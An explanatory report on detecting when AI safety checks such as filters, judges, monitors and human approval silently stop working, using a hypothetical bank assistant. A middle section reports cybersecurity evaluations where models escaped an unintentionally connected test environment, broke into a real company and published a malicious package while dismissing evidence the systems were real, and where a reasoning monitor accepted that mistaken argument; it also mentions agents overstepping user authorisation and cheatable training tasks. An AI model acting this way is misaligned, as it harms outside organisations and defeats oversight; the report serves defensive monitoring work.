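Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Screening the training data for toxic content would not prevent this, because the examples contain none.

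A model can stop refusing harmful requests while its other abilities barely change. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless fine-tuning of the speech model Kimi-Audio raised the success rate of harmful requests by 53 percentage points on one test but lowered accuracy on a reasoning test by only 5. A bank that repeated only its quality tests would probably approve such a model. Repeating one safety test may not be enough either, since *SafeTune* (2026) warns that a single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary.

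Guard models that read only text don't depend on activations, but their error rates are still measured on particular models' writing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how a judge that works on one model's answers can be less accurate on another's because the styles differ. Replacing the assistant's model could therefore change a guard's miss rate even if the guard stays the same.

### When the check itself changes

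Even if the bank kept its model fixed, its check could change, because suppliers can update a filter without changing how customers call it. A corporate customer described a possible case in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum. Azure's filter had blocked two Korean requests as high-severity violence. It now let them through with a low severity score, although the customer had not changed any settings.

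The requests were for the latest IT news and news about the situation in Yemen, so the lower scores were probably more accurate. But the customer could not tell whether the filter had improved or stopped working properly, and asked Microsoft for a history of changes. In its published reply, Microsoft recommended filter settings and recorded the case as resolved, without explaining the lower scores. The post is one customer's account and does not establish that Microsoft updated the filter.

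Operators who use a language model as a judge face the same problem when they move to its next version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares old and new versions of three open models on the same research proposals. It distinguishes three kinds of change, which call for different responses.

| What changes | Can a new threshold restore the old decisions? | Response |
|---|---|---|
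| All scores move up or down together | Yes | Adjust the scores |
| Some items change places in the ranking | No | Score everything again |
| Most items get the same score | No | Don't use the new judge for this task |

Mistral-Small 3.2 made the last kind of change, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so an employee who spot-checked the explanations would have found little wrong. The same model could still tell good work from bad on a set of code reviews, so testing it on those would not have revealed its failure on proposals. These judges rated quality, not safety, but a safety judge that returns scores could fail in the same ways.

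A stricter judge can also lower the average score of the bank's answers, and engineers might then blame the assistant and undo a good update. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the assistant by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. Changes to the assistant cannot affect those answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the assistant.

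### Guarantees that do not mention the model

Retesting after every update would be unnecessary if a check's guarantee held for any model. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* when this is possible for systems that propose actions, such as robots and agents. Their check first works out which actions are safe in the current situation. The system then carries out a proposed action only if it is one of these, and otherwise switches to a fallback already shown to be safe. The earlier rule that the bank's agent may refund no more than the original fee fits this design if larger requests go to an employee.

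For a run of T steps, the guarantee is:

chance of a violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α₁ is an upper limit on the chance that the set of allowed actions at step 1 contains an unsafe action, and η is the chance that the safety argument made at design time is wrong. If a run has 50 steps, each α is 0.01% and η is 0.1%, the chance of a violation is at most 0.6%. No term refers to the model, so the bank could replace the model, even during a run, without changing this limit.

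A check that judges proposals one at a time gives less protection when a blocked agent can keep trying different ones, because each unsafe proposal is another chance for the check to make a mistake. If the check wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, an agent that submits ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. A new model that retries more often could therefore raise the risk even if the check's error rate stays the same.

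Removing the model from the argument leaves other preconditions. As with the fixed rules described earlier, the data must be right and every refund must pass through the check. There are also three others:

- Nothing the model writes may influence which actions the check allows.
- The fallback must be safe, which depends on the employee who handles the remaining requests.
- The definition of a violation must cover the harm that matters.

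In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for safety layers outside the model. But they point out that a filter for a robot's physical movements cannot tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Such filters need a list of unsafe conditions and an accurate model of how the robot moves, and both are often inadequate outside controlled settings.

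Wan and colleagues also prove that if a genuine complaint and a false one look identical in the bank's records, any such check that allows the genuine refund at least 90% of the time must also allow the false one at least 90% of the time. Only better information about the complaint would let the check tell them apart.

### A test environment with an open connection

When AI companies measure a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, they usually switch off the safeguards that would block such behaviour. This is safe only if the test environment contains the model. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which the test environment failed to contain the model.

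Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's network. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the evaluation company that supplied the environments, the environments were connected to the internet without either company knowing.

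The models then broke into real organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

The failed assumption was that the environment had no route to real systems. Nobody had adequately verified this before the runs, and the prompt presented it to the model as fact. While the tests were running, the network logs and the models' reasoning contained plenty of evidence against it. In all four of its runs against the company, Opus 4.7 eventually stated in its reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.

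Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching might have had time to intervene. But Anthropic monitored only some high-risk tests in real time and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It discovered the incidents only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems |
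| April | The earliest of the other three incidents took place |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment |
| July 23 | Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identified three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations |
| August | Anthropic found the January incident |

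The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions themselves. The January incident took longer to find because the first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. Both explanations can be true, because a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents, and a more careful model might have stopped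 when it saw that the isolation had failed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on how the test environment was configured. Anthropic now asks its partners and its own staff to verify the environment's isolation before every test and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity in real time. In its internal tests, a classifier blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Prompts must also specify which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model has no access. If someone misconfigures the network, such a claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, while an instruction still applies.

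### When a guard shares the model's mistakes

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably detected such behaviour. But monitors designed to review a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic found that they had accepted the model's mistaken argument that the environment was simulated.

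A second check adds less protection when it shares the first one's mistakes, as when two filters have the same scope. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of runs, and a guard misses 10% of harmful actions overall. If the guard also misses 10% of this agent's harmful actions, harm gets through in 0.1% of runs. But if it misses 60% of them because the same arguments mislead both the agent and the guard, harm gets through in 0.6%. Testing the guard on other harmful actions would not reveal the difference.

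Guards can make the same mistakes because they read the model's own account of what it is doing, or because they were built from the same base model or trained on similar data. The Mythos 5 case is evidence for the first cause, but it does not show how much a shared base model or similar training data matters.

An operator can reduce the first problem by hiding the model's explanations from the guard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works this way for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. When the developers included these, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user asked for.

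The classifier is itself a Claude model, so it may share weaknesses with the agent. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user, which is much the same error that an agent often makes when it oversteps.

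### What human approval needs

Human approval works only if the reviewer has enough time, information and authority. If the bank's agents send one employee 400 refund requests in an eight-hour shift, the employee has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "duplicate fee, 6,000 rupees", the employee cannot see that the fee was 600. If managers complain whenever the queue grows, it is easier for the employee to approve requests than to question them.

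Approval rates for coding agents suggest that many people stop reading permission requests. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to read. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design.

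Many users go further and turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off requests for shell commands in Claude Code or used a mode that skips all permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Human approval is still a feature of the product, but it provides no protection in those sessions.

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so the testers' attention also seemed to fade.

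The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers would have added little as a second layer, because they caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That is less than half their overall rate, perhaps because the commands that were hard for the classifier to detect also looked harmless to people.

Anthropic sells the product whose automatic mode did so well in this comparison. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Some may have trusted the agent too much and others may have been in a hurry, but the study cannot separate the two. Its results are stronger evidence about people clicking through frequent requests than about an employee who reviews a few large payments a day. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes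 changes to live systems themselves.

Reviewers can also dismiss a real problem that an automatic monitor has found. While training its models, Anthropic used monitors to flag faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model could complete by cheating. People then reviewed each flag and sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

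## Detecting that a precondition has failed

Most of the failures described so far raised no alarm. An operator who has written down each check's preconditions can build alarms that go off when one fails. It makes sense to start with alarms that need a few lines of code and end with those that need people to read messages.

No official standard explains how to detect that a precondition has failed. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) summarised three workshops and 87 papers for NIST and found a lack of trusted methods and guidelines. Correct labels for live traffic often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist, and logs are scattered across the parts of a system. The bank can partly solve the logging problem by giving each customer request one identifier and recording it in the gateway, the document store and the refund tool, so that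 an engineer can later reconstruct which checks ran.

### Assertions on every request

An assertion is a condition that a program tests each time it runs, like the precondition monitoring in Eiffel. The bank could assert the following before it accepts a verdict:

- The text is no longer than the longest text in the bank's tests, and the check scanned all of it.
- The file is of a type that the application can convert to text.
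- The bank has tested the check in the language and script of the message.
- An answer about fees comes with at least one passage, and the passage's effective date is within the limit for that subject.
- The versions and settings of the model and the check match those in the last test.
- A verdict exists for this exact message, from this exact check.

The last assertion would have exposed the unscanned file uploads in AISIX, where the log fields for guardrail evidence stay empty. The program can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each message and require a verdict that carries the same hash. A company that has to convince outsiders can use a system like the one described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), which runs a published guardrail inside a sealed part of a processor and attaches a signed certificate to every response. The customer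 can then verify that this guardrail ran on this input before the response came out, but not that its verdict was right.

It also helps to record the number of attempts, since each retry adds another chance that a check will approve something unsafe. If a check was tested on single proposals and an agent makes dozens, the check is being used outside the conditions it was tested under.

When an assertion fails, the operator should count the verdict as invalid even if it later turns out to be right. Or's definition of silent failure in robots similarly includes any case where a system authorises an action on insufficient evidence, whether or not the action was safe.

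Assertions take almost no computing time, and operators can use the assertion logs to measure what share of all traffic is out of scope. Assertions miss whatever a program cannot observe, such as a typing error in the fee schedule. They also depend on accurate input. The language condition relies on language identification, which makes errors, and a supplier may change a model without changing its version label.

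*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects unannounced changes to a model by sending it fixed prompts and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the next tokens with those it assigned earlier. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. It needs a statistical test because the probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same. Only some suppliers return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the same problem as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and the cost of the queries. An alarm from either method shows that the model has changed, but the operator still has to find out whether the checks around it have become worse.

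### Checking the assumptions behind each step

Some preconditions are too loosely defined to check with a line of code. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a recurring office task into a program that operates a computer. Each line of the program assumes something about the screen. If a cookie notice covers a web form, for example, a click on the email field does nothing, and every later step runs on an unchanged page.

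The system runs a verifier before each step that would change anything. The verifier gives a model that reads both images and text the task, the proposed step, the reason for it, the current screen and the steps so far. The model answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step should run now, and the verifier blocks the step if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. This check also catches most failures of the previous step, because the proposed step assumes that the previous one worked.

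To test the verifier, the researchers started correct programs from unexpected screens, which produced 24 steps that it should have blocked. It wrongly passed 17 of these steps with one model and 6 with a second. With the second model, it also interrupted between 9% and 25% of the runs in which nothing was wrong, compared with at most 8% with the first. Because there were only 24 cases, the second model's true rate of wrong passes could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%. Each verdict took about 1.5 seconds, so checking 20 steps would add half a minute to a task.

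The verifier has preconditions of its own. It requires an explanation of why each step is there, but in one set of programs 99.9% of the steps had no comment giving one, so the researchers had another model write the explanations. The verifier also passes a step if the model it queries answers neither "yes" nor "no", so an operator who copies the design should log those cases separately.

Suh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by first running the verifier in shadow mode, in which it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The operator then picks the lowest threshold that keeps wrong interruptions within an acceptable limit. The bank could introduce its own assertions in shadow mode too, since a badly chosen length limit could otherwise stop a large share of valid requests on the first day.

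### Statistical tests for changed inputs

Assertions cover only the conditions that somebody listed. A statistical test can reveal that traffic has changed in a way nobody expected. A common choice is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers. Suppose the bank has the lengths of 1,000 messages from its test period and 1,000 from this week. The test has four steps:

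1. For every length, calculate the share of each set that is that long or shorter.
2. Find the length at which the two shares differ most.
3. Calculate how large a gap chance could produce. For two sets of n messages from the same source, the gap exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) about one time in 20. With n = 1,000, that limit is 6.1 percentage points.
4. Raise an alarm if the largest gap exceeds the limit.

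| Length | Test period | This week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 words | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Up to 500 words | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| Up to 2,000 words | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

If the largest gap at any length is 10 points, the test raises an alarm. With only 100 messages in each set, the alarm threshold would be 19 points, and the test would miss the same change. With a million in each set, the threshold would be 0.2 points, and trivial differences would set off the alarm. An operator with a lot of traffic should therefore decide in advance how large a gap matters.

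The test is likely to miss changes in a small part of the traffic. If 1% of messages change completely, no share can move by more than one percentage point, and the bank would need about 37,000 messages in each set for a gap of that size to exceed the limit. If harmful messages make up 0.1% of traffic, the bank would need about 3.7 million messages in each set to detect a complete change in them. Running the test separately for each language and route helps in the first case, but it does little to detect changes in harmful messages, because the bank doesn't know which of its unflagged messages are harmful.

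An out-of-distribution score instead rates each message by how little it resembles the test data. A simple version converts messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distance from a new message to the nearest tested one. The bank could raise an alarm when this distance is greater than it is for 99% of in-scope messages. This can catch a single strange upload on the day it arrives. But at a million messages a day, it would also flag about 10,000 ordinary ones, and a new kind of fraud in familiar wording would score as normal.

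### A change in inputs is not a change in accuracy

Both methods measure whether traffic has changed, which is only loosely related to whether a check still works. If the bank launches a savings account, the topics will shift as customers ask about it, but the input filter may still catch threats as well as it did before.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example of the reverse, in which the inputs keep exactly the same distribution while the correct labels change, so a classifier that was always right starts to make mistakes. A test of the inputs would not detect the change. The bank has this problem whenever it changes a fee without updating the document store.

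In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how well several detectors separate damaging changes from harmless ones. They kept each probe and its threshold fixed, updated the underlying model, and ran stored prompts through both versions of the model. They counted a change as damaging if the probe's false alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The table covers 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer.

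| Detector | Damaging changes flagged | Harmless changes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in AUC | 2% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probe's scores | 97% | 54% |
| Share of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| The same share, estimated from the mean and spread of the scores | 92% | 90% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught nearly every harmful change but also flagged almost half of the harmless ones. AUC, which ignores the threshold, was almost useless. In one update, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 15% while AUC fell by only 0.006. The two detectors that worked well measured the false alarm rate directly, and an operator can run either after an update without collecting new labels.

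Stored harmless prompts don't directly measure misses, but they can hint at them. When a probe was moved from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, its false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. A sudden drop in false alarms is therefore a good reason to test for misses, even though the bank's staff would probably welcome it.

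### What unlabelled traffic cannot reveal

In general, nobody can estimate a filter's miss rate from unlabelled live traffic alone, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled test data and the new inputs, determining a classifier's accuracy on the new inputs requires an assumption about how the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

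For example, 100 of the 1,000 messages in the bank's test were harmful. The filter caught 80 of them and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones, for a total of 125 flags. It now flags 200 of every 1,000 live messages, and there are at least three possible explanations for the increase.

| Explanation | Harmful messages | Missed | Harmless messages flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are more harmful messages of the same kind | 200 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
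| The mix of messages has changed, but flagged and unflagged ones are harmful as often as before | 146 | 18 | 72 | 12.5% |
| The filter misses a new scam and wrongly flags a new harmless topic | 150 | 100 | 150 | 67% |

Statisticians call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift. A method that assumes one will give the wrong answer when the other is true, and neither method will detect the third case. Collecting more messages doesn't help tell the cases apart. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point for a related problem, where more unlabelled inputs describe the inputs more precisely but cannot show which of the explanations compatible with them accounts for the labels.

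Estimates of a classifier's error rate can still be useful when their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues propose a simple method. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of labelled test data, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of the test data falls below, then uses the share of live traffic below that level as the estimated error rate. In tests mostly on image datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But when Shire and Kim adapted it to their probes, it flagged only 48% of the damaging changes. The method assumes that errors still come with low confidence, which is doubtful for safety classifiers that stay confident while they fail.

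### Known-answer tests

A more direct approach is to test the check on items whose correct verdict is known and count how many it gets right. Suppose the bank sends 20 harmful messages each day to a filter that normally catches 90% of such messages, and raises an alarm if the filter catches fewer than 15. If the errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm.

| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm in one round |
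|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 98% |

With daily rounds, the bank would have about four false alarms a year. It could repeat the round after each alarm and act only if the second round also fails. This would practically eliminate false alarms and still detect a fall to 50% about 96% of the time.

A single round of twenty items would usually miss a small decline, such as the fall in the catch rate from 90% to 82% in the earlier example, where a tenth of harmful requests went out of scope. If the bank instead adds up ten rounds and raises an alarm when the filter catches fewer than 170 of the 200 items, it will detect that fall about 84% of the time, with the false alarm rate still near 1%.

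The calculation assumes fresh items in every round. If the bank reuses the same 20, a filter that hasn't changed will usually return the same verdicts, and the round adds little evidence about the catch rate. A fixed set is still a sensitive test of whether the filter has changed, so it is worth keeping one alongside the fresh items. The bank should keep both private, because a supplier might otherwise train the filter on them.

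The test items have to take the same route as real traffic. An engineer who sends them straight to the filter will not find out that a guardrail is no longer attached or that the gateway skips uploaded files. The bank would therefore send them from test accounts, using the same app and formats as its customers. The refund tool must recognise these accounts so that no money moves, but the checks must not recognise them, or they might treat the items differently.

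Above all, the items must vary in the properties that the preconditions concern, such as language and length. If all 20 are short English messages, the filter could miss every threat in Hindi and still pass. A few Hindi items are not enough. If four of the 20 are in Hindi and the catch rate in Hindi falls from 90% to 10%, the total caught would drop below 15 and trigger an alarm in only 38% of rounds. With 20 Hindi items counted separately, an alarm would be almost certain. Covering short English messages, Hindi in each script and long uploads in this way takes 80 items a day and raises the chance of at least one false alarm from about 1% to 4%.

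Shire and Kim provide some evidence that testing on inputs with known answers catches failures that other methods miss. They altered a model so that a probe would overlook one category of harmful prompts. For one of the categories tested, detection fell in three of five attempts while AUC and the estimated false alarm rate looked normal. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed all three failures. The researchers designed this test after seeing the failures, so it may work less well on new ones.

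The bank could test its other checks the same way. To test the groundedness check, it could ask the assistant about fees and compare the answers with the payment database, which would also expose an outdated fee schedule. To test human approval, it could plant faulty refund requests in the queue, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its study of coding testers. Employees should know that managers do this, and the bank should not pay out a planted refund that an employee approves.

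Running the test items takes little effort, but writing and renewing them takes time. They also cover only harms someone has thought of. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out that such tests measure performance on the tester's own items, which may differ from what customers send.

### How long a hidden failure lasts

Industrial safety engineers have long dealt with equipment that fails unnoticed. An emergency valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years, and if it jams, nothing looks different until it has to close. Plants therefore close these valves at regular intervals to test them, a practice engineers call proof testing.

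A failure that is equally likely at any time between two tests goes undetected for half the interval on average. If failures are rare and repairs quick, equipment with a failure rate λ and a test interval T is therefore out of action about λT/2 of the time. Suppose routine changes silently break the bank's filter twice a year. Monthly tests would leave the bank unprotected for about 30 days a year, weekly tests for about seven, and daily tests for about one.

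A failure lasts half the interval between test rounds, on average, only if every round detects it. If each round detects it with probability d, the average duration is T × (1/d − 1/2), where T is the interval. If the catch rate falls to 50%, d is 98% and the average is close to half the interval. If the catch rate falls to 82%, d is 14%, so weekly tests would take about seven weeks on average to detect the fall. A failure that the tests don't cover, such as one in a language they omit, can last indefinitely.

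### Labelled audits

Unlike known-answer tests, an audit of real traffic can find harms nobody anticipated. Staff read a sample of messages and decide which ones the filter should have blocked. A random sample is a poor way to find misses because they are rare. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful and the filter misses 10% of it, 10,000 random messages will contain about ten harmful ones, of which the filter will have missed about one.

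Labeling mistakes by the staff could easily obscure that result. If they wrongly label 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, the same sample will contain about ten false discoveries, so a second person should review every apparent miss.

In a stratified audit, reviewers divide traffic into groups and read more messages from the groups where misses are likely. Suppose the filter passes 994,000 messages a day, including 100 harmful ones, and 80 of the harmful ones are among the 10,000 messages that scored just below the threshold. Reading 1,000 messages from that group would reveal about eight misses, which suggests about 80 in the whole group. Other useful groups are messages in a new language, long uploads, conversations that ended in a complaint, and requests that failed an assertion.

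Such an audit can show that a problem exists, but not that the rest of the traffic is free of misses. If staff also read 1,000 of the other 984,000 messages and find no misses, misses could still make up as much as 0.3% of that traffic, or about 2,950 messages a day. Staff would have to read nearly 30,000 messages without finding a miss to lower that limit to 100 a day.

A more efficient way to set an upper limit on the miss rate is to start from harmful items found by other means. The bank's fraud department could pick 300 messages at random from confirmed fraud cases and look up what the filter did with each one. If it missed none, its miss rate on that kind of message is probably below 1%, by the same calculation as for the language tests. The cases must have been found without the filter, because if investigators found them by following up its alerts, it would score 100% however many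 other messages it missed.

A model can help staff decide which guardrail verdicts to review. Faulkner and colleagues trained models to predict whether a guardrail's verdict was correct, then tested them on datasets the models had not been trained on. For one guardrail, the fifth of verdicts that the best model rated most trustworthy were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth it rated least trustworthy. But its probabilities were off by about 21 points on average. The researchers conclude that such models are good for ranking verdicts and much less useful for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy. Their datasets contained many attacks, and the guardrails were right only 58% to 69% of the time, so the ranking may be less informative on ordinary traffic.

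Audits are the most expensive method, and privacy rules sometimes prohibit them. For example, some customers' contracts forbid the supplier's staff to read their messages. Complaints are a weak substitute. One participant in NIST's workshops observed that mostly unhappy people answer automated requests for feedback. A user who has just received help committing fraud has no reason to complain.

### Disagreement between checks

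An operator can also run a second check on the same traffic as the safeguard and record where the two disagree. The second check can run in shadow mode, so it doesn't delay or block anything. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber used shadow mode for a different purpose. Uber ran a new guardrail in this mode on production traffic and found legitimate requests that the guardrail's list of permitted topics had left out.

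Audits find misses more efficiently when staff read the messages on which the two checks disagree. Suppose the second check catches 80% of harmful messages, wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones and makes its errors independently of the first. It would flag 80 of the 100 harmful messages that the first filter misses each day, along with about 5,000 harmless ones. Staff reading these flagged messages would find one miss in every 63, instead of one in 10,000.

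The overlap also gives an estimate of how much harm there is in total. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals:

estimated harmful messages = caught by the first check × caught by the second / caught by both

If the first check catches 900 cases, the second catches 800, and 720 cases are in both groups, the estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000, so the first check misses an estimated 10%. Staff have to remove the false alarms before counting, or work from a labelled sample.

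The estimate is too optimistic when both checks miss the same kind of message. Suppose neither can detect 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages because both handle Hindi badly. Of the other 900, the first check catches 810, the second catches 720, and both catch 648. The formula then gives a total of 900 harmful messages, so the first check again appears to miss 10%, although it actually misses 19%. How often the checks disagree would barely change either.

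The second check should therefore differ from the first in its base model, its training data and preferably its method. For example, the groundedness check could be paired with a program that looks up the fee in the payment database. The flip rate described earlier is a weaker substitute, because it compares a check only with itself. A sufficient-context test evaluates an answer differently from the groundedness check but depends on the same passages. When disagreement between the checks rises, the operator learns that something has changed but still has to find out which check is at fault.

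### Matching detectors to preconditions

Rao and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on how often to monitor or what should trigger a new evaluation. It seems sensible to run known-answer rounds on a fixed schedule and a full retest after any event likely to break a precondition. A full retest measures both error rates again on a labelled set of the kind used before launch, since 20 items are enough to raise an alarm but too few to estimate a new error rate.

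| Precondition | Detectors | Events that require a retest |
|---|---|---|
| The text has a tested length and format | Assertion on length and file type; known-answer items inside long documents | A higher length limit, a new file type or a new way of assembling the input |
| The language and script are ones the check handles | Language identification; a separate known-answer count for each language and script | A launch in a new country or language |
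| The reference is present and current | Assertion on its identifier and effective date; questions with answers in the payment database | A price change or a move to a new document store |
| The reference is true | Comparison with an independent source; labelled audit | A correction to a document, or a complaint about a wrong answer |
| The monitored model is the one in the test | Assertion on the version; stored prompts; tracking of token probabilities | An update, fine-tuning, quantization or a new system prompt |
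| The check itself has not changed | A fixed set of known-answer items | A supplier's update, or a new tier or threshold |
| The check runs on this path | A verdict that matches the message; known-answer items through every route | A new tool, endpoint or gateway version |
| Any harm is visible within one message | Audits of whole conversations; known-answer conversations | A new tool, longer conversations or a handover to another agent |
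| The test environment has no outside connection | An attempt to connect to an outside address before every run | A change to the network or its supplier |
| The reviewer has time and attention | Planted requests; time spent on each decision | A rise in requests, new staff or a new review screen |

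## What the system should do when a check is not valid

When a precondition fails, the bank's engineers may get an alarm, but a customer is still waiting for an answer. The program around the check has to handle the request, usually within a second or two and with nobody watching, so the bank needs to choose in advance what the program will do.

### A third verdict

The program cannot make this decision if a check can return only "safe" or "unsafe". The check needs a third result, "not validly checked", for any request that it did not evaluate or that it evaluated when its preconditions did not hold. Examples include Model Armor's result for skipped scans and the "cannot be checked" label for groundedness checks.

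If the filter crashes or times out, the program receives an error or no reply and can record the third verdict directly. But if an English-only filter receives a Hindi message, it returns "safe" as usual, and the bank's own code has to discard that answer because the language assertion failed. Suppliers' settings for failed checks mostly cover crashes and timeouts, so an operator who picks the strictest setting may still accept invalid verdicts.

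The program also needs a strict definition of a usable answer. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* explains how LiteLLM, a gateway like AISIX, handles replies from a guard called Cygnal, which scores each text from 0 to 1. LiteLLM accepts a reply only if it contains a number in that range and no error flag. It counts the check as failed if the score is missing, written as text or above 1, or if an error flag accompanies a valid score. This avoids the mistake of approving a text whenever the guard's reply doesn't contain the word "unsafe".

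LiteLLM logs these cases under a separate status, "guardrail_failed_to_respond", but by default it lets the request through. An engineer who reads the log can see that the check failed, but the customer gets the same answer as if it had passed.

### What suppliers' software does by default

A system fails open if it lets a request through when the check cannot give a valid verdict, and fails closed if it stops the request. Several large suppliers' systems fail open by default.

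OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes two modes for handling a check that cannot run. In the default, "Fail-Safe Mode", the check returns a result of no violation and the request continues. In "Fail-Secure Mode", which developers have to turn on, the library raises an error. The page's example of a failure is an invalid model name. In the default mode, a typo in that name could disable the check on every request until somebody noticed.

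The default mode's name is confusing because "fail-safe" means nearly the opposite in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" as a design principle and credits the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. The principle is that a system denies access unless it finds a reason to permit it. An engineer who knows this older meaning might assume that OpenAI's default mode blocks unchecked requests.

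Azure's filter also fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has status code 200, which means success, and the only sign of the problem is an error object among the filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An October 2024 version of the page, titled *Content filtering*, describes the same behavior, but by April 2026 the documented name of the field containing the error had changed from "content_filter_result" to "content_filter_results". Code that looks for only one of these names might miss the error, so developers should test their code on a real response.

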